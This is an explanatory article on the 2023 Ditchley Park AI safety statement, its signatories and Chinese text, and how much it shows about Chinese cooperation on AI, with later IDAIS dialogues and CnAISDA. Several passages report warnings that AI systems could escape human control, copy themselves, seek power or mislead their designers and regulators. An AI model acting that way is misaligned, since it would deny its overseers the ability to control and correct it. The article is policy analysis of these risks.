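# The 2023 Ditchley Park statement on AI safety as evidence about Chinese cooperation

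## The Ditchley Park meeting, the text of the statement and its signatories

The Ditchley statement is a joint statement on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Nineteen people, most of them scientists, signed it in October 2023 after a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Some worked in China, and the rest worked mostly in North America and Europe. The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series in which Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI. The organisers also call the document the IDAIS-Oxford statement.

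The statement usually comes up when someone proposes that countries jointly restrain the most dangerous AI work and someone else replies that China will not cooperate. Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, made that objection in the same month as the statement. After the British government invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, she wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak urging him to reconsider, as Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) records. The Independent quoted her view that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit.

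The dispute continues. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, the China scholar Samm Sacks judged that a formal agreement between Washington and Beijing "may be near impossible", though she thought the two leaders could do something useful without one. Those who are more hopeful point to what Chinese scientists and officials have already said. In Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue, the supporter of a negotiated pause mentions "pretty successful low-level discussions with Chinese scientists". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collects Chinese statements as signs of a wish to coordinate. It quotes Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who both signed the Ditchley statement.

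The statement refers to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in October 2023. It also refers to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The signatories therefore endorsed a much stronger claim than that AI could cause fraud or job losses.

### A Track II meeting

Ditchley was a Track II dialogue between private experts from different countries, none of whom spoke for a government. Track I talks are official, while in "track 1.5" meetings officials take part unofficially alongside outside experts. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) adds that Track II participants can have close professional links to officials, so long as everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity.

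Guest and colleagues' main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain together to discuss nuclear arms control. Soviet participants at Pugwash had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. Guest and colleagues expected the same imbalance between Chinese and American participants in AI dialogues, and thought it might limit what the Chinese side could say. Fynn Heide, the third author, signed the Ditchley statement and was its press contact, so they were not outside observers.

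Chinese and Western experts had discussed AI before the Ditchley Park meeting. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast episode from July 2026, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years of experience in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which puts its start around 2019. A series of workshops on AI ethics across Eastern and Western cultures also dates from 2019. The Ditchley meeting centred on catastrophic risk, which had not been the workshops' main focus.

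Four people convened the meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, ran an AI institute at Tsinghua. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) still presents Yao and Zhang as co-initiators of the first dialogue.

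FAR AI, an AI safety research non-profit, organised and facilitated the event. Its partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, whose declared aim is to renew democratic societies and alliances. FAR AI announced the result on 30 October 2023 and CHAI on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit.

Both announcements describe the meeting's purpose in nearly the same words: to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare further cooperation against worst-case outcomes. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) includes human extinction among those outcomes, but CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) omits it from that sentence. CHAI also printed a remark from each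 convener. Zhang emphasized heavy investment in safety research and Yao emphasized working together as a global community, while Bengio and Russell wanted developers to prove their systems safe or not build them. All four signed a text that contains both ideas.

### What the signatories asked for

The statement has six paragraphs. The first is a single sentence, in which the signatories call coordinated global action on safety research and governance "critical" to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

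The second paragraph is about cooperation. The signatories call AI safety a "global public good" that should receive public and private funding, and they want safety advances shared widely. They say governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, are responsible for preventing the worst outcomes from malicious or careless actors and for reining in "reckless competition". To that end, they ask the international community to create "an international coordination process for advanced AI".

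The statement then lists the risks, roughly from nearest to most distant. Malicious people can already misuse frontier systems, because the developers' safety filters are easy to get around. The systems produce convincing misinformation and may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. Future systems may escape human control altogether, which the signatories call a serious risk. Even aligned AI, meaning AI that does what it is supposed to do, could destabilise existing institutions or strip them of power. Taking these risks together, the signatories believe that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

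The fourth paragraph covers domestic regulation and is the most detailed. The signatories recommend:

- mandatory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold, with open-source copies and derivatives included
- government monitoring of large data centres, and tracking of AI incidents
- independent third-party audits of frontier developers, covering both information security and the safety of the models
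- a duty on developers to give the authorities their risk assessments, their risk-management policies, and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside evaluations and after release

Registration is meant to let governments see emerging risks that they currently miss. Including open-source copies makes the demand much heavier. Anyone can run or alter a model once its developer publishes it for download, so registration has to cover many people besides the developer. The duty to predict behaviour is also unusual, and it lets a regulator test a developer's understanding by checking whether the predictions were right.

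The fifth paragraph introduces red lines, which are behaviours or capabilities that an AI system must never show. A system that crosses one must be shut down immediately, along with every copy of it. Governments should cooperate to build and maintain the capacity to do this. Developers bear the burden of proving to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross the lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. In 2023 the signatories did not specify the red lines or the capability threshold for registration.

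The statement's last topic is research. The signatories say that advanced systems must be demonstrably aligned with their designers' intent and with appropriate norms and values, withstand attackers and rare failures, and remain under sufficient human control. They think this needs "immense research progress" and a global network of institutions devoted to it. They call on leading AI developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development to safety, the only figure in the document, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

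Little of this requires one country to trust another. A government could require registration, audits, data-centre monitoring and proof of safety at home, whatever its rivals did. The international part consists of the coordination process, the joint shutdown capacity, the research network and the sharing of safety advances, and the signatories describe each of these in a sentence or less. They do not mention cross-border inspections or penalties for a state that breaks its commitments. The text has no legal force, although AGORA, a public archive of AI governance documents, lists the IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023) as "enacted" on 31 October 2023.

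### The Chinese version

CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese, with no note on which version prevails. If the Chinese signatories had wanted something milder in their own language, comparing the two versions would show it. They match closely on most points. The table lists where they differ, along with two phrases that press reports later got wrong.

| English text | Chinese text | Closer rendering of the Chinese |
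|---|---|---|
| AI "may pose" an existential risk | 将…构成生存性风险 | AI "will pose" an existential risk |
| developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" | 必须向监管机构证明…以获得监管机构的批准 | developers "must prove to regulators", so as to obtain their approval |
| "global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | "common interest of the whole world" |
| "existing institutions" | 现有的社会机制 | "existing social mechanisms" |
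| "international coordination process" | 国际协调过程 | the same |
| "one third" of AI R&D | 三分之一的人工智能研发经费 | one third of AI R&D funds |

The first row matters most. The Chinese sentence uses 将, which marks the future in written Chinese, and has no word for "may". The translator used such a word, 可能 ("may" or "possibly"), three times earlier in the same paragraph, for the help to terrorists, the escape from control and the damage to institutions. The Chinese sentence still begins with "we believe", and it predicts a risk, not an extinction, but it is firmer than the English. This may be a translator's slip, though a sceptic would expect the Chinese to be weaker than the English.

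The Chinese wording in the second row is also firmer. It uses "must" instead of "should" and refers to the regulators' approval instead of their satisfaction, which sounds like a licensing requirement.

Economists use "global public good" for a benefit that is open to everybody and that one country's use does not diminish for the others, so each country is tempted to let the rest pay for it. The Chinese translation, 全球的共同利益, conveys that everyone has a stake in AI safety, but not the point about who pays. It would be a mistake to read a Chinese reservation into this, because the Chinese text of the third IDAIS statement, from Venice in 2024, uses the standard economic term, 全球公共产品. "Social mechanisms" is vaguer than "institutions" and sounds a little less like government, though here too the motive is guesswork.

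An early comparison of the versions, in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the UK Summit* (2023), reached different conclusions. It relayed GPT-4's answer that the Chinese version put more weight on the responsibility of leading AI nations and was stronger on red lines and bureaucratic process. The claim about process holds up, given the line about approval. The other two do not, since both versions single out the leading nations in the same way and ask for "clear" red lines. Mowshowitz also worried that the Chinese version mentioned existential risk more briefly, but each version gives it one sentence, and the Chinese sentence is bolder.

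### What the press got wrong

Many readers in the AI safety community encountered the statement through a newspaper excerpt that circulated on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the excerpt, the group called for "an international regulatory body" and wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety. In both language versions of the statement, the signatories instead asked for a coordination process and for one third of research budgets.

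The rounded percentage is harmless. The reference to a regulatory body is a more serious error, because a regulator makes and enforces rules, while a coordination process might be no more than a regular series of meetings. A reader of the excerpt would conclude that prominent Chinese scientists have endorsed an international AI regulator, but the Ditchley text does not support that conclusion. The forum post repeats the mistake in its title, *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The newspaper also said that AI poses an existential risk, not that it may pose one, which matches the Chinese version but not the English.

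Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mistakenly places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, where governments met some weeks later. The scientists met at Ditchley Park, and no government signed their statement.

### Who signed

The excerpt had a further effect: it made the statement look like a mainly Chinese document. Of the nineteen signatories on CHAI's list, four held posts in mainland China at the time:

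- Andrew Yao, dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences at Tsinghua University, who also held a professorship at the Chinese University of Hong Kong
- Ya-Qin Zhang, chair professor of AI science at Tsinghua and dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research
- Yi Zeng, professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directed a laboratory for brain-inspired AI, and founding director of the Center for Long-term AI
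- HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI)

Counting the Chinese signatories by surname would overstate their number by including people at institutions outside China. Xin Chen was a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, Yang-Hui He was a fellow of the London Institute, and Dawn Song was a professor at Berkeley.

The rest were largely academics. Besides Russell and Song, the signatories from American universities were Ed Felten of Princeton and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Max Tegmark of MIT. Besides Bengio, those from Canada were Roger Grosse and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Sana Khareghani of King's College London had headed the British government's Office for AI. Karine Perset, who is listed without a post, worked on AI policy at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Elizabeth Seger and Heide came from the Centre for the Governance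 of AI, a research organisation. The last signatory, Adam Gleave, headed FAR AI, an organiser of the meeting.

No serving Chinese official signed the statement, and neither did the head of any Chinese AI company, though Ya-Qin Zhang used to run Baidu. HongJiang Zhang's post at BAAI comes closest to a link with both government and industry. Guest and colleagues describe BAAI as a quasi-government organisation that is funded by the central and municipal governments and was one of the leading developers of frontier models. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed either. Other people may have attended, because CHAI published a list of signatories rather than attendees, and Guest and colleagues advised organisers of such dialogues to consider keeping some participants' names from the public.

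## How far a scientists' statement counts against the claim that China will not cooperate

"China will not cooperate" can mean that Chinese experts do not take the danger seriously (the recognition claim), that the Chinese government will not make an agreement (the negotiation claim), or that it would sign one and then cheat (the compliance claim). A statement with four signatories from mainland China can be strong evidence against one of these claims without being evidence against another.

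### Who holds each version

Thomas Mahnken heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank in Washington. On 25 June 2025 he told a House of Representatives committee that Americans might move too slowly because they worried about everything that could go wrong. He added, "My suspicion is there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" (U.S. Congress, 2025). He offered no evidence for this version of the recognition claim, but there is a decent case for it. In 2017 Beijing set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how it has since crushed the independent groups that might have pressed for caution. A country where few people can object to a technology may well underrate its dangers. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) adds that Beijing's rush to progress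 has invited disaster before.

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks Beijing will not agree to limits on AI for now. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, argued that Beijing fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with a dangerous model. He put China eight months behind, and a government that thinks it can close such a gap will not accept limits that keep it open. McGuire grants that Beijing has long asked for a dialogue on AI safety, but he thinks it wants to use the dialogue to get American technology. He expects that Beijing would start to want limits if tighter export controls widened the American lead.

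Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that a treaty would bind only one side, because American courts would hold American companies to it, while the Communist Party could decide whether Chinese companies obeyed it. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* gives two precedents. Japan left the naval treaties in 1934, after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a huge secret weapons programme. AI looks worse than either case, because nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors once counted battleship tonnage.

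Defenders of cooperation mostly answer the claim that China will not negotiate. MIRI concludes from the quotations in its memo that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" since at least 2017. The memo does not cite the Ditchley statement, and most of its thirteen entries concern officials or government bodies. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause mentions the talks with Chinese scientists only when asking whether China would agree to one, and admits that this is "not obvious". To address cheating, the supporter proposes that each country monitor the other's data centres. Separating the two questions is sensible, and people who cite the Ditchley statement against every form of scepticism would do better to separate them too.

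### How much a fact should move an opinion

A fact supports a hypothesis to the degree that it is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. To update an opinion, one states it as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing would make a serious agreement on AI safety, or odds of 0.25, and then learns of the Ditchley statement. If such a statement is 1.5 times as likely if Beijing would make an agreement as if it would not, the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability to about 27 per cent. If it is five times as likely, the odds rise to 1.25 and the probability to about 56 per cent. The size of the increase therefore depends largely on how likely Chinese scientists would be to sign such a statement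 even if their government had no intention of agreeing to anything.

The statement is strong evidence against Mahnken's suspicion that there is no conversation in China about the risks of AI, with a likelihood ratio certainly above 5. If he were right, it would be very odd for China's only Turing Award winner and three other senior figures to have signed a text about existential risk twenty months before Mahnken spoke. But a sceptic can still make a weaker recognition claim, that *most* Chinese experts are unconcerned, and four signatures are little evidence against that.

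For the negotiation claim, a likelihood ratio between 1.1 and 1.5 seems fair. The ratio is close to 1 because the scientists might have signed regardless of what their government intended. It is slightly above 1 because a government opposed to any agreement would have had some reason to discourage them from signing. A ratio of 1.2 raises the probability from 20 per cent to 23 per cent.

For the compliance claim, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the statement leaves the claim's probability roughly unchanged. A government would be content to see its scientists call for international rules whether it planned to keep its word or cheat.

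MIRI's thirteen entries are far from independent, so their number does not make up for the weakness of each one. Yi Zeng alone appears in four of them, and Chinese officials repeat an agreed line, so each repetition adds very little evidence for a reader who already knows it. By comparison, thirteen independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 20 per cent to 98 per cent.

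### The guest list

The statement cannot show what most Chinese experts think, because the organisers of a meeting on extreme AI risks invite people who worry about those risks. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the website of the meeting series, gives the series' purpose as mitigating risks from AI, and anyone who thought those risks imaginary had little reason to travel to Oxfordshire.

Finding that out requires looking at people the organisers did not pick. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three scientists who did not sign at Ditchley. In 2015, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI was writing about machines that surpass the human brain, and in 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said in a 2022 speech that people had already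 lost control of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate.

So there was a conversation, and part of it predated the Ditchley meeting, though it may be a small one. The post covers these men because they are among the most vocal on safety, which is the same selection problem, and it describes some of their ideas as confused. Huang's academy has produced little safety research, and Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

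Surveys avoid the problem of hand-picked experts, though their questions cover other things. *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?* reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. In it, 60.7 per cent thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, and about 26 per cent thought it would be safe regardless. Surveillance worried the students most, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. The wider public seems optimistic about AI. Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus* cites a finding that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45 per cent of Americans. This does not contradict the students' answers, because people can expect great benefits from a technology and also fear a small chance of catastrophe, but it does suggest that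 the Chinese signatories were more worried than their compatriots.

### Cheap talk and courtesy

Signing the statement committed nobody to anything. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk, because people can easily send it regardless of their intentions. A Chinese professor might also sign out of politeness to Western colleagues, or because he enjoys belonging to an international circle of far-sighted scientists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* grants that this last motive is plausible in some cases, especially where the engagement is recent and limited.

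The post's reply is that most of the warnings it collects were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and were not publicised abroad. Nobody trying to fool foreigners would do that. This is a good argument that Chinese scientists in general are sincere, but it applies much less to the Ditchley statement, which came out of a meeting in England, organised by a Western non-profit and timed for a British summit. Those circumstances make it among the easiest of Chinese scientists' statements on AI risk to explain as courtesy.

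The statement still counts as evidence because of what individual signatories had said before it. Yi Zeng had signed two open letters on the dangers of AI in the spring of 2023, and in July, according to MIRI, he told the United Nations Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction. So he was not just being polite to his hosts when he signed in October. But anyone who had followed his public statements would have learned nothing new from his signature.

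A statement that commits the speaker to nothing can still carry information when speaker and listener partly want the same thing. Even McGuire believes that both countries want to keep AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists, so a Chinese warning about those weapons is easier to believe than one about, say, the proper level of American chip exports.

### The overlap with *Managing AI Risks*

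In the same month as the Ditchley meeting, twenty-four researchers made very similar demands in a short consensus paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). They asked companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to register models, collect incident reports and monitor the use of supercomputers. Six of the researchers, including all four conveners of the Ditchley meeting, also signed the Ditchley statement: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Gillian Hadfield and Dawn Song.

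The paper recommends protection for whistleblowers, legal liability for developers, and governments ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable systems, none of which is in the Ditchley statement. Both texts include red lines, but the paper defines them as capabilities that trigger safety measures a company has committed to in advance, whereas in the Ditchley statement they trigger the shutdown of the system and all its copies.

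Twenty of the paper's authors worked outside mainland China, so the demands it shares with the statement are better read as proposals from an international group that some Chinese scientists were willing to endorse than as a Chinese programme. The two documents should count as one piece of evidence about Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who put their names to much the same ideas twice in one month. Yi Zeng and HongJiang Zhang signed only the statement, while Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Qiqi Gao of a law university in Shanghai contributed only to the paper. Together, the documents carry the names of six people from mainland institutions.

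Chinese readers may pick up their worries about AI from Western writers, but that does not make the worries insincere. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports on more than sixty mainland media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were mostly urgent and credible, though they often avoided discussing US–China rivalry and Communist Party control.

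### Scientists and the state

According to Wang, Chinese experts may advise the state within official limits but cannot form an independent source of pressure on it. American scientists can campaign against their government's policy and sometimes win, but Chinese scientists mostly cannot, so a reader used to American politics will overestimate the political weight of a statement like this one.

However, those limits also give some information about what the authorities tolerate. Wang describes how they deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, and suspended her social media account after she criticised state surveillance. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, at the same university, signed a text about human extinction and mandatory audits, and Tsinghua still advertises their part in the dialogues. The authorities evidently tolerate discussion of the subject. Toleration is much weaker than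 support, but it is the main reason to put the ratio for the negotiation claim above 1. Chinese scientists can also influence policy by supplying ideas before the leadership has decided what to do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

The remaining objection is about motive. Dodge and Hochberg point out that China is behind in AI models and chips, and that whoever is behind gains when everybody slows down. On this view, we should expect China to call for restraint, and the call deserves no credit.

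The objection and McGuire's argument both start from the fact that China is behind. McGuire infers that China will refuse limits because it wants to catch up, whereas Dodge and Hochberg infer that it will seek them. Alexander's supporter agrees with Dodge and Hochberg on this point and counts it as good news, since a country that is losing a race has more reason to stop it. Selfish motives can still lead a country to make an agreement, and many arms treaties rest on nothing else. But they make compliance less certain, because a country that signed in order to slow its rival would be tempted to continue its own development.

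The Ditchley text fits the theory of a Chinese manoeuvre rather badly. McGuire says that Beijing uses AI talks to complain about export controls, but the signatories mentioned neither these nor chips. They did ask for safety advances to be shared widely, which would help whoever is behind. But the registration and audits they wanted would burden Chinese developers as much as American ones.

### The Pugwash precedent

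Noema, like Guest and colleagues, compares the dialogues to the Pugwash Conferences of the Cold War. Admirers of Pugwash most like to cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was based on the argument that missile defences, though they look harmless, give the other side a reason to build more missiles. Two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, made this argument at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, and their Soviet colleagues were sceptical. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defence when he met President Johnson in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives the scientists a good share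 of the credit, because the Soviet participants were persuaded over years of meetings and passed the argument on to officials at home.

The size of that share is disputed. The Soviet leadership had other reasons to sign. Its missile defence around Moscow was expensive and not very good, its offensive missiles were catching up with the American ones, and from 1967 the United States was planning a defence of its own. McGuire credits fear for the earliest agreements, because nuclear talks achieved nothing until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the hotline and the partial test ban followed within nine months. Pugwash had already been meeting for five years when the crisis began.

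Soviet scientists attended the Udaipur meeting eight years before Moscow agreed to limit missile defences, but they did not yet accept the idea. An American who took their attendance as a sign that Moscow would agree would have been right mostly by luck. If the meetings mattered, it was through slow persuasion, and they were a poor guide to what the Soviet government wanted at the time. The Chinese signatories at Ditchley, by contrast, already agreed with the proposal, but whether their government agrees is a separate question, as it was for the Soviet government.

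The Pugwash meetings did not predict compliance either. In the spring of 1972, after years of these meetings, the Soviet Union signed both the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. It largely kept the ABM Treaty. Its one flagrant violation was a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983 and the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989. It broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale, which Western governments learned only from defectors. One difference between the treaties was that satellites could photograph a radar but not the work inside a laboratory.

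## Later dialogues and the signatories' influence inside China

The Ditchley signatories wanted red lines but did not say where to draw them. At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, a larger group did. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
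- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines

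Regulators could disagree about the meaning of words like "unduly" and "substantially", but the Beijing text is much tougher on enforcement than the Ditchley one, which contains no penalties for states. The Beijing signatories proposed that a country should have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met a common standard.

The third dialogue took place in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked developers to submit a safety case before releasing any model above a set level of capability. This is a structured argument that a system is safe, like those engineers already write for nuclear plants. The statement also called for states to agree on emergency plans for severe AI incidents, and for governments and philanthropists to fund research on ways to verify what developers, and eventually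 other states, claim about their AI. Such checks could use audits, software logs or mechanisms built into chips.

That last request is the first in the series to address cheating. Someone who wanted to help Beijing secretly break an agreement would have little reason to ask for better ways to detect violations. But the scientists' signatures did not bind Beijing, just as they had not at Ditchley.

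The Beijing signatories repeated Ditchley's demand for one third of AI research spending. It is less clear whether the Venice signatories did, because AGORA's copy of their text has only "a significant fraction" of the global total, while the version Noema printed still has one third.

The July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai focused on deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for safety evaluations before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, noted that much of this repeated earlier texts. The new element was that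 the signatories now described the danger as present rather than future.

### London, 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and Tsinghua University names Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among those who signed the resulting statement. The university's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and Chinese. The signatories expected that within a year people with very few resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have, and that biological misuse would follow. The Chinese translation is no milder, though it changes "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

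In some ways the London signatories asked for less than their predecessors. They wrote that frontier systems could already carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks, a capability that comes close to the fourth Beijing red line and may cross it. The Ditchley signatories had prescribed immediate shutdown if a line was crossed, whereas the London signatories called for testing, delayed release and identity checks for users. The London text mentions neither red lines nor existential risk.

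They were bolder in other ways. They said that the United States and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate, while the Ditchley signatories had referred only to leading AI nations. They also wanted a legal compact to set the thresholds for delaying a release. They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Many of the leading developers of such models are Chinese, so Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were endorsing a restriction that would heavily affect their own country's companies. That is harder to explain as courtesy than a general warning about the future.

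### Who kept signing

The table shows the number of signatories by where they worked, based on the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | All signatories | Worked in mainland China | Of the four from Ditchley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 3 |
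| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 2 |

The counts in the last two columns of the Venice row may be one too low. Ya-Qin Zhang is not on that list, but he attended the meeting according to the organisers' account, and Noema published a photograph of him there.

Yi Zeng and HongJiang Zhang did not sign in Shanghai. This need not mean that they changed their minds, since they may not have been invited. Zeng is still active in the field and contributed, along with Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the review of the science that Yoshua Bengio leads. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also sit on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose principles include human oversight and the ability to interrupt a running system.

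The four lists of signatories include 25 people from mainland institutions, 11 of whom signed more than once. The group has grown, though the two lists with the most mainland signatories come from the two meetings held in China, which were easy for them to attend.

The signatories' positions are more informative than their number. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She no longer speaks for the ministry, but a retired diplomat of her rank has a good idea of what the authorities will accept and would be unlikely to defy them three times. Of everyone on the four lists, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, came closest to representing the state. Both worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that evaluates AI systems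 and helps set standards.

The companies represented varied from one statement to the next. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of Stepfun signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the four statements.

### From the dialogues to CnAISDA

In February 2025 some of the same people launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. Guest and Fynn Heide have written together about AI dialogues, so this is not entirely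 an outsider's view either.

Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build the association. Yao brought scientific prestige and a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the body that wrote the science ministry's 2021 norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Yi Zeng promoted networks with similar names during 2024 and runs a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing. Fu Ying became the association's public champion, although its website does not mention her. All four had signed both the Beijing and the Venice statements.

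The connection shows in the wording too. CnAISDA presented a six-point document at its launch, and several phrases closely resemble ones from the dialogues.

| IDAIS statements, 2024 | CnAISDA document, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | "able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
| "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
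| "set early-warning thresholds" (Venice) | "set early warning thresholds" |
| cooperation "is achievable despite geopolitical tensions" (Venice) | "strong willingness toward cooperation" on safety "despite geopolitical tensions" |

This is good evidence that language from the dialogues reached a body with official backing. But the CnAISDA document omits most of the stricter demands, including compulsory registration, safety cases, independent audits and loss of market access. It encourages countries to invest more in safety, without the dialogues' target of one third of research budgets. It also makes the United Nations the central platform, which is Beijing's usual preference.

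CnAISDA consists of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of AI. Its job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than a hundred people. CnAISDA did not test models, though some of its members did. Its English name puts safety before development and its Chinese name reverses the order, which may suit each audience.

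For some months the government's role was unclear. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that the founders had acted "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, he was the first official to confirm this. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still found the relationship ambiguous. A year later the association seemed to be doing much the same work. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the association held a workshop in Shanghai for more than seventy participants, where Yao warned of misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion" and described a Tsinghua team's progress on safety tests.

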